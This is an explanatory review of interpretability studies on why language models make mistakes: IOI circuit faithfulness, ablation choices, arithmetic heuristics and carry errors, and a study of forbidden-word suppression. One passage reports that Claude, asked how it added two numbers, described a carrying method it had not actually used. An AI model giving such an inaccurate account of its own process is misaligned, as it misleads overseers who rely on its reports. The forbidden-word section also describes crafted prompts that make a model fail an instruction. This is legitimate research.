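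The other route starts at the correct name, the indirect object, where the extension adds five heads from the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10). Two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the circuit, but only at the second mention of the subject, where they detect the repeat. Together with later MLPs, the five heads alter the keys that the name movers use to find the correct name. As a result, the positive name movers retrieve it less, and the negative name movers, which lower its logit, retrieve it more. In one case this gives "Vanessa" a higher logit than "Katie".

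When the researchers copied only these keys into the original circuit, it made the model's mistake on 35 of the 137 prompts. Copying the keys at any other position reproduced none of the mistakes. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than the 137 prompts, at least 18 of the errors can arise by either route alone.

The extended circuit still fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors, and nobody has shown that the same two routes cause errors in other models or tasks. But these results explain why the published circuit fails to reproduce so many mistakes. Mean ablation averages over prompts with different objects, which removes information about the particular object from everything outside the circuit. None of the circuit's 26 heads has the published role of reading the object, so most errors that depend on it disappear.

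### Worst cases on ordinary prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They used resample ablation to test the published circuits for IOI, docstrings and the greater-than task. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts and calculated the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all one million pairs.

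The average divergence on IOI was 5.15 and the highest was 14.64. Of the ten worst pairs, four involved a kiss, two a necklace, and four a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active when the object is romantic. The basketball pairs fit this idea less well. When they grouped all the prompts by object, the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace", but it also did badly on some other objects and combinations of object and place. Their data contained only eight objects, so something other than romance could easily explain the pattern.

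Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made the test deliberately harsh by pairing any prompt with any altered prompt. In the original IOI study, both prompts used the same sentence template, and in the dataset used here, the altered prompt normally had the same object and place too. In the worst pair, Sean gives Tiffany a basketball, while in the altered prompt Daniel gives a drink to Samuel and Adam. The model's output was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them", which would sensibly complete the altered sentence. Some of the failure thus comes from information that the ablation introduced. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this way of pairing prompts by arguing that the published explanation of IOI does not depend on the object or the place, so changing them should do no harm.

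With the usual matched pairs, the average divergence on IOI dropped to 0.59, but the worst case was still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. Of the ten worst matched pairs, eight involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring. All ten used the same sentence template, about two people who had a lot of fun somewhere. In all ten, the model gave the right name while the circuit gave the subject's name.

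Zhang and colleagues studied the reverse failures, in which the model is wrong and the circuit is right. Computations outside the circuit could explain both findings if they use the object and sometimes favour the correct name, sometimes the wrong one. That is plausible, but neither study tested it, and the model may process kisses and necklaces differently from the objects that led to the 137 errors.

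On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one altered prompt, which had an argument called "file". In most of them the circuit answered "file", a name that did not appear in the original prompt. The greater-than circuit was much closer to the model. Its worst cases paired a sentence that leaves the model few choices, such as 95 to 99 for a dispute that began in 1694, with one whose year ends in 01, which permits nearly any number. Even then, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's in all ten of the worst pairs. With matched pairs, the highest divergence was only 0.60. These prompts produce only right answers, so this is good evidence about the model's right answers but not about its mistakes.

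### How much depends on the ablation?

All of these scores depend on how the researchers run the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices they must make, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which values to substitute, and whether to treat each token position separately. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all six choices the same way.

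The original method gave the 26-head IOI circuit a score of 87%, but reasonable alternatives gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and ablating every position lowered it. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers using another method might have trusted the circuit less or found a different one.

The score even depends on whether researchers average the margins before dividing the circuit's by the model's, or divide first and then average the ratios. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average margin. But it recovers 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, which averages to 137.5%. On the IOI data, Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that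 the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that much of this spread is harmless. Faithfulness on one prompt is a fraction whose denominator is the change in the model's output between the original prompt and the altered one. If the model hardly reacts to the alteration, the denominator is close to zero, and even a tiny discrepancy between circuit and model produces an extreme score. Across several tasks in two small models, including one where the model must choose a singular or plural verb, extreme scores usually occurred on prompts with a small denominator. The raw difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so Wu and colleagues would judge circuits more leniently on them.

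This answers the complaint about extreme percentages well, but it does not vindicate the IOI circuits, because error agreement counts identical answers and has no denominator that could inflate it. Leniency on close calls would also be risky for anyone studying mistakes, since many errors are close calls and would tend to lose weight in an average that already gives them little.

The choice of ablation affects error agreement. For the hand-built IOI circuit, it was 15.2% under mean ablation, 40.6% under resample ablation and 10.0% under optimal ablation. The resample figure is less encouraging than it looks, because correct agreement also fell to 91.2%, and when there are only two answers, random flips will reproduce some errors by accident. The gap between correct and error agreement depended heavily on the method, ranging from 46 to 92 points across the four IOI circuits and three kinds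 of ablation.

The ablation also affects which circuit researchers find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing both the patching method and how EAP-IG combines prompts produced an almost entirely different greater-than circuit in a Llama model. Of all the connections in either circuit, only 8.6% were in both. Wu and colleagues found that a model can use different circuits for differently worded prompts of the same task.

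One response is to test a whole range of replacement values instead of a sample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that proves the circuit's logits stay within a set distance of the model's for every value in a chosen range. Within that range, the result would not depend on which values a tester happened to pick. The proof would bear on model errors only if it covered some inputs that the model gets wrong.

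Miller and colleagues conclude more generally that the ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose true circuits are therefore known. Three circuit-finding methods had lost points in an earlier test for missing connections that carry only positional information. Resample ablation leaves that information intact because it is the same in both prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against only the connections that matter under resample ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

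Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name, and they designed their ablation to treat the object as irrelevant. A defender of the IOI circuit could therefore argue that its failure to reproduce the model's errors does not refute their claim. But the claim would then be narrower than an explanation of what the model does on these prompts.

### Why reproducing the errors is not enough

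For the wider claim to hold, the circuit must reproduce the model's errors. If the model answers "John" and the circuit, run under the stated ablation, answers "Mary", then something outside the circuit determined the model's answer, and we can't identify it by studying the circuit alone.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The full model, treated as its own circuit, has an error agreement of 100% but explains nothing. Adding a constant to one logit can also reproduce some errors. Even small circuits that match the model on every input may support different explanations of how it works.

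Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly and, on average, 536 consistent ways to interpret each one as a set of logic gates. Most of these explanations are incompatible, and the outputs give no reason to prefer one over another. The network makes no errors on this task, so error agreement could not have distinguished between them either.

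It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which do far more varied work. Méloux and colleagues found fewer interpretations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, though the decline levelled off after four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

More demanding inputs do not necessarily show which circuit best matches the model. The forum post *how far can observation take us* repeats the XOR experiment and compares the surviving circuits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. In a network trained with noise, the two best circuits remained hard to tell apart. In a network trained without noise, one circuit matched the model better on noisy inputs and another on distant inputs.

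## Why do language models get simple sums wrong?

Some language models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules, and they seem to make mistakes when these rules give the correct answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues found such rules in all four models they studied. On sums with numbers up to 300, one of these models, Llama3-8B, gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right. The researchers explain in detail how the rules produce correct answers, but say much less about why a model sometimes gives a particular wrong answer.

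### From "226 − 68 =" to 158

Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce 158 in a single step. To find the components involved, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching, with unrelated sums such as "21 + 17 =" as the altered prompts. The computation runs roughly as follows:

1. The first MLP adds detail about each number. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, for instance, and another for numbers ending in 8.
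2. Attention heads copy this information to the "=" sign. Head 16.21 copies the first number, head 2.2 the minus sign and head 15.13 the second number.
3. From layer 16 onwards, MLP neurons at the "=" sign respond to patterns in the numbers or their result. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the answers in that range.
4. Many small increases like this add up, and 158 ends up with the highest logit.

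Each of these neurons applies a *heuristic*, a simple rule that holds for only some inputs and favours certain answers when the input fits a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues describe five types of heuristic.

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example that fits 226 − 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in some interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | The first number is even |
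| Pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | None |
| Multi-result | The answer is one of a few unrelated values | None (division only) |

The circuit needs six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. It includes all the MLPs, but in each later layer about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness. Of the resulting 3,200 neurons per operation, a matching program assigned 91% to at least one heuristic. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on prompts that did not. The model still got most of the affected sums right, partly because other heuristics also supported the correct answer.

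The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 is for all four operations together, with individual scores ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues calculated it on prompts the model answered correctly, using the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. This ratio can be close to 1 even when the circuit gives a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 158, and the circuit gives 158 a logit of 19.6 and 168 a logit of 20. The circuit answers 168, but the ratio is 0.98. If the ratio is 0.5 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96.

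### Too few heuristics, or too little support?

Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways this mechanism could fail. Too few heuristics might apply to a prompt, or those that apply might not raise the correct answer's logit enough, either because a neuron that should fire does not or because it fires but barely raises that logit. They compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong with 50 that it got right.

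The researchers first counted the heuristic neurons associated with each prompt. Prompts the model got wrong had more of them on average than prompts it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain the failures. The researchers then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the correct answer, taking into account how strongly each neuron fired. The total was slightly higher on average for prompts the model got right. They concluded that the model fails mainly because these neurons promote the correct answer too weakly.

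This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is thin. The two averages differ only slightly, so many prompts the model got wrong could have strong support, and many it got right could have weak support. Llama3-8B gets multiplication wrong most often, so if the wrong answers included more multiplications, part of the difference might also come from the operation. The researchers did not strengthen the neurons on prompts the model got wrong to see whether the correct answer returned, so there is no fix rate or break rate for the proposed cause.

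A model can represent part of the correct answer even when it gets a sum wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. Probes on the model's later layers identified the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. Because the data were balanced so that the model was wrong about half the time, the probes must have succeeded on roughly 80% or more of its errors.

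Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer, which the model fails to decode fully. The probes might instead have learned to do the addition themselves, but then they would probably have recovered the correct sum reliably from layer 5, where the input numbers were already easy to read. They could do so only in much later layers.

Some of the weakness may come from how the model represents numbers. In many models, the initial codes for number tokens vary in regular waves as the numbers increase. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that departures from this pattern explain some arithmetic errors, and that moving imprecise codes closer to the pattern improves accuracy. A neuron that should fire for numbers ending in 8 might well fail to fire for 68 if the code for 68 is slightly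 off.

Later layers can also introduce faults. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that removing layers that pushed the developing answer away from the wave pattern improved accuracy on multiplication and division in four of six cases. Both experiments changed a suspected cause and improved the results, which Nikankin and colleagues could not do by comparing averages.

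### Why does one particular wrong number win?

The margin by which the correct answer wins depends on the support for its strongest rival as well as its own. Suppose, as an invented example, that three heuristics decide the answer to 226 − 68. One adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 2 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number from 150 to 159. The correct answer, 158, gets 5, while 168 and 178 get 4 each. If the third heuristic fails, all three numbers get 4, and a small contribution from another part of the model decides between them. Measuring the support for 158 would show that it is weaker than usual, but not which number the model will choose.

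A direct test would be to take a prompt the model gets wrong, add up the neurons' contributions to every possible answer, and check whether the model's actual answer has the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues report only the contributions to the correct answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found separate pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku for estimating a sum's approximate size and finding its last digit. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95. The second pathway relies on what the researchers call *lookup table* features, which act like entries in a memorised addition table for single digits. The example suggests that wrong answers should usually share some properties with the right one, such as its approximate size or last digit.

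When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for an input ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for an input ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The pathway is therefore less simple than a diagram of it suggests.

These experiments induced errors in a sum that the model gets right, so they do not show what happens when it makes a mistake on its own. The two pathways suggest that a poor estimate could be one cause. With a last digit of 5 and a rough estimate of 92, the nearest candidate is 95. If the estimate slipped to 89, the nearest would be 85. Forgetting to carry the one would give the same answer, but neither pathway carries a one the way schoolchildren do. A model that answers "17+25=" with 32 may likewise have misjudged the size of the sum, so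 the wrong answer alone does not identify the cause.

Asking a model how it did a sum would not reliably show why it got the sum wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not the method it had used. They suggest that the model learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

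A faulty lookup feature could also cause mistakes in text that does not look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 + 9 was active while the model predicted the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

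### Near misses in longer sums

The clearest explanation of why a particular wrong digit wins comes from models that write long answers one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 10,000 sums with three ten-digit numbers each. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate how much the columns to the right will carry. Wen and colleagues call the exact amount the *carry potential*:

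Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the correct digit is 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds down. An error of 0.03 makes no difference if Φ is 1.51, but if Φ is 1.98 it raises the carry from 1 to 2, and the digit comes out one too high. Wrong answers did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number. In the final layer, their activations mostly fell between the clusters for neighbouring digits.

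This explanation identifies the sums at risk and the digit likely to replace the correct one. It cannot predict which of those sums will fail, because it treats the noise as random. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that the noise comes partly from attention spread thinly over long inputs and partly from superposition.

Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on 10,000 additions of two numbers with up to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Many errors occurred at *close carries*, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. In both cases the carry potential is within 0.1 of a whole number, where Wen and colleagues would expect errors. Close carries seemed to go wrong independently of one another. If each fails with probability *p*, the model gets a sum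 with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 2%, ten close carries would leave an 82% chance of a correct answer.

The other common mistake was misalignment, or adding the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. Together, the two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues therefore trace many misalignments to how the model splits numbers into tokens. This cause could hardly show up in Nikankin and colleagues' sums, where every number is one token. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly.

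Multiplication produces a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplications. The noisy-carry model fitted the errors of Qwen3.5-2B worse than a flat line would. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

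Heuristics for size and for odd and even numbers would produce such errors if they worked more reliably than the heuristics for individual digits. But Bolton and colleagues examined only the outputs, so they cannot tell whether such heuristics caused the errors. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested. Errors in the highest columns of the longest products were mostly off by one, which again suggests trouble with carrying.

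### Moving activations from a right answer to a wrong one

Models often get a sum right in one format and wrong in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code. On 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B was right 75.4% of the time with symbols, 96.9% with code and 65.3% with word problems. The researchers asked whether the model uses different neurons for each format or the same neurons in different states.

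For each of the three formats, the researchers ranked the neurons in each later layer by their effect on correct answers. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top in all three. For each transfer between formats, they used sums that the model got right in one format (the donor) and wrong in another (the target). They then patched the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the donor run into the target run.

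When the transfer used neurons that ranked in roughly the top 50 of their layer in every format, it corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction errors in Llama-3-8B and 80% to 85% of multiplication errors. It corrected about 90% of division errors when the donor was a word problem, but results varied more when the donor was code. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost no errors. Naganna and colleagues conclude that these failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of separate circuits.

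The experiment narrows down where the fault lies. The model can solve these sums, because it gets them right in the other format. Once the shared neurons have the right activations, nothing else in the target run stops the model from giving the correct answer. So in most of these errors, the shared neurons either received poor information or responded badly to it.

But the transfer could just carry over the answer. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 up to the last layer, and by layer 19 a probe could read the correct answer from the model with more than 50% accuracy. Many of the copied neurons respond to the result itself. Among the shared neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B, labels that describe the result, such as its range or its digits, outnumber labels that describe the inputs by more than three to one. If the donor's neurons indicate that the result is between 150 and 180,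 has a 5 in the tens place and ends in 8, together they specify 158, so copying them would correct the answer whatever had gone wrong earlier.

One way to check would be to copy in activations from a different sum. For example, the target prompt could be "226 − 68 =" and the donor a correctly solved word problem with the answer 41. If the model usually gives the donor's answer, here 41, the neurons carry the answer. Naganna and colleagues describe a condition with mismatched sums, but they discuss recovery rates only for matching sums and random neurons. The test should measure how often the model gives the donor's answer rather than the recovery rate, because a mismatched donor should rarely produce the target's correct answer under either explanation. Copying only the neurons that respond to the inputs, or only layers before the answer becomes readable, would also help distinguish the two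 explanations.

Even a transfer that passed these checks would leave open why the model got the sum wrong, because it requires a successful run on the same sum. It would show that the neurons were in the wrong state, but not what put them there. Naganna and colleagues also did not test whether copying activations from failed runs into successful ones reproduces the specific wrong answer.

### A fault that begins in training

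How a model learned explains some of its failures. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training and found that its heuristics developed gradually. The earliest version that was good at arithmetic already relied on them. The researchers suggest that models may learn simple strategies early and keep reinforcing them, even though a more general method would make fewer mistakes.

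In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a more extreme case, in which training never produces a working method. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, solely on multiplying pairs of four-digit numbers. It had two layers with four attention heads each. After ordinary training, it got about 81% of the digits right, but fewer than 1% of the complete products.

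The same network reached 100% accuracy with a different training procedure, *implicit chain-of-thought*. The training examples at first included written intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed until only the question and answer remained. The network therefore had enough capacity to multiply, but ordinary training had not taught it how.

The difficulty lies in the middle digits. The network writes the product starting from the last digit, and Bai and colleagues describe what it needs for each digit as a running sum:

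ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

The *a* and *b* terms are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero. The last digit of ĉₖ goes in the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. The answer's first digit from the right depends on one product, a₀ × b₀. The fourth, at k = 3, depends on ten products, because the carry depends on all the products from earlier positions.

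Under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the first two digits of the answer and the last, and later the third, but never the four between the third and the last. When the researchers changed single digits in the question, its predictions for those four did not respond to all the inputs they should depend on, whereas the successful network's predictions did. The successful network's first layer stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the ones it needed.

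A network with 12 layers failed in the same way. But when Bai and colleagues added a training signal for predicting the running sum at each step, the two-layer network got 99% of the products right. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because adding what they said was missing fixed the failure. However, the fix is specific to multiplication and requires knowing in advance which intermediate value the network should learn.

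Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication does not inherently require combining distant pieces of information. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a two-dimensional grid and trained a network with only 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. The network learned from numbers of two to six binary digits and made no errors when tested on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. Transformers given the same grid learned to perform a single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it many times.

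This is a good argument against blaming the task itself, but it does not undermine Bai and colleagues' explanation. Wei accepts that the long-range dependency is real for a transformer that reads a line of text, as language models do. The comparison also favours the small network, because the grid already contains every product of two digits and the network was trained on the correct result of each intermediate step. Bai and colleagues' second remedy also depended on supplying correct intermediate values.

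It is unclear how much of this applies to a general language model such as Llama3-8B, which learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Bai and colleagues explain why a network almost never gets a long product right, but Llama3-8B gets most short products right. A missing method alone would not explain why it fails on some of them and not others.

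## Can knowing how a model succeeds predict where it will fail?

Researchers can sometimes predict where a model will fail from knowing how it succeeds. They have done this for a small network that only adds numbers, and for a narrow rule about carrying in larger language models. But the published account of indirect object identification (IOI) implied that GPT-2 small should fail on prompts it mostly gets right. If such predictions were reliable, leaving wrong answers out of circuit studies would matter much less, because researchers could work out the mistakes from the mechanism.

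### A carry that travels too far

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Like Qwen3-4B, it writes the leftmost digit first and so must anticipate carries. By ablating the heads and studying what they attend to, Quirke and Barez worked out how the network calculates the middle digits of its answer:

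1. One head adds the two digits in the digit's own column.
2. Another checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or to exactly 9.
3. The third checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.
4. The MLP combines the three results. It adds 1 if the next column carries by itself, or if that column totals 9 and the one after it carries.

The network can therefore account for a carry that starts up to two columns ahead. That is enough for 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through one column totalling 9. In 445 + 555, the carry passes through two such columns, so it starts three columns ahead, which is beyond the network's range.

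| Answer digit | Own column | Next column | Column after that | Algorithm's digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 10, so add 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 | 10, so add 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 = 0 | 9 | 9, so add nothing | 0 | 1 |

The correct answer is 1000, but the algorithm gives 0. The thousands digit depends on the units column, which is three columns away.

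As this account implies, the network gave the correct digits a high probability on sums like 45 + 55 and a low probability on sums like 445 + 555, even though Quirke and Barez had added more sums of the second kind to its training data. A second network, with a different starting point, training method and answer format, had the same weakness.

The problem would barely show up in an ordinary test. If the digits are random, two neighbouring columns both total 9 in 1% of sums, and the column to their right carries in 45% of those. The thousands digit is therefore at risk in about 0.45% of sums.

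Quirke and Barez say they predicted the failure by analysis and then confirmed it. Their analysis began with what any method of addition must do, which already suggested that long carries would be hard. Their paper presents the network's trouble with these sums before the detailed algorithm, so the algorithm may partly be an explanation after the fact. Low probability on the correct digit also does not show that the network writes the 0 that the algorithm would produce. Even for this tiny network, they did not work out the method for the first two answer digits or test how the MLP combines the heads' results.

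### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a similar rule for language models, but with less lookahead. They studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time. Under this rule, the model estimates the carry into a column using only the total of the column to its right. If that total leaves two carries possible, the model picks one at random.

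For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. The tens column carries 1 whether or not the units do, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and the tens column carries 1 only if the units do. The rule therefore gives 3 or 4 as the first digit with equal probability, although the correct sum is 402.

To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums. In the three sets where the tens column did not total 9, both models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When it did total 9, accuracy fell to 77% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma if the units carried, and to 71% and 86% if they did not. Probe results also supported the rule. While the models were choosing the first digit, a probe could identify the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, but it identified the middle digit noticeably more often.

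The rule therefore identifies difficult sums well. Its predictions of how often the models fail look even better at first. A column of two digits has 19 possible totals, from 0 to 18, and only a total of 9 is ambiguous, so Baeumel and colleagues calculate an expected accuracy of (18 + 0.5) / 19, or 97.4%. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%.

But the 19 totals are not equally common. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so with random digits the rule should be right only 95% of the time. The models also get more than half of the ambiguous sums right, so they are not choosing at random. These two discrepancies partly cancel, which makes the agreement look closer than it is.

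Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, so more totals are ambiguous. With four numbers the carry can reach 3, so any total ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. The table compares the published predictions with the models' accuracy on the first digit when the prompt contained no solved example.

| Numbers added | Predicted | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
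| 4 | 87.8% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 43.6% | 15.8% |

Accuracy falls further than predicted, especially for Gemma, so something besides the carry must go wrong in long sums. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained few long sums. The predictions are much closer when the prompt includes one solved example.

Baeumel and colleagues' most convincing test used a third model, Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits as one token. It got the first digit right in all 200 of the difficult three-digit sums. If it also looks only one digit ahead, it should make errors where one token ends and the next begins. The researchers therefore gave it six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, in which a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the last digit of the answer's first token. Accuracy on that digit dropped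 sharply, as the rule predicted.

The noisy-carry account of longer sums could also explain these results, because it too predicts errors when a column totals 9. However, it implies that errors should be most common when the units total is close to 10, whereas the one-digit rule implies that the units make no difference. Comparing error rates across units totals would help to distinguish the two.

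### Suppression in the wrong place

Researchers can also find a failure without understanding the whole mechanism. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, studied how Llama-2-7b-chat avoids a word that its instructions forbid. A prompt might ask which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in but forbid the word "California". This, too, was a study of a mechanism that works, because it included only facts that the model answers correctly when a different word is forbidden, and only prompts on which forbidding the right answer has a strong effect.

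The researchers divided the model into 1,057 components and copied the outputs of some of them from prompts that forbid the right answer into prompts that forbid a wrong one. Copying the outputs of 35 components, 28 of them attention heads, was enough to suppress the right answer as strongly as forbidding it in the prompt does. The most important heads generally attend to the forbidden word and lower its logit.

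But some of these heads also attend to words that the prompt does not forbid. One, head 27.29, favours "California" wherever it appears. Tony Wang and colleagues used this to design a prompt that should make the model fail. They forbade the irrelevant word "floor", and the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. When they changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

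They also tested the cause by copying activations from the run without the extra words into the run with them. Restoring the top suppression head alone raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%, which made it the top answer again. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and adding four MLPs raised it to 94.3%. The proposed cause therefore accounts for nearly all of this failure.

The mechanism also helps explain which wrong answer appears. When a prompt forbids the right answer and the model avoids it, the model usually gives the next-ranked answer that isn't a close variant of the forbidden word. For example, if the leading candidates are "Football", "Futbol" and "Tennis" and the prompt forbids "Football", the model will probably answer "Tennis".

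Tony Wang and colleagues did all this without fully explaining what determines where even one suppression head attends. Their knowledge let them construct particular failures, but not estimate how often suppression misfires in ordinary use. The same two words also worked on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. The researchers found no prompt that worked on the 70-billion-parameter version, but they had not examined its heads in the same detail.

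### When the IOI algorithm predicts the wrong thing

The IOI algorithm that Wang and colleagues published discards the repeated name, so it has no name left to output if both are repeated. They wrote such prompts by adding a middle sentence like "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary something. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7% on ordinary ones. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

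The circuit was partly successful at predicting errors. A second "Mary" did cause errors, as the circuit implied, but the model still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they themselves do not fully understand what the model does with these prompts.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the test by running the circuit as well as the model on these prompts. Its DoubleIO prompts also mention the indirect object twice, with a middle remark such as "Mary was happy". TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, which makes hers the most frequently repeated name. Taken literally, the algorithm should then discard "Mary" and answer "John". The margins below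 compare the two names, and faithfulness is the circuit's margin divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On DoubleIO prompts, the model's average margin corresponds to giving the right name about 89% of the two names' combined probability, so the verbal algorithm predicted worse performance than the model achieved. The circuit itself overpredicted performance on TripleIO prompts, where its margin was slightly higher than on ordinary prompts while the model's fell by almost two thirds.

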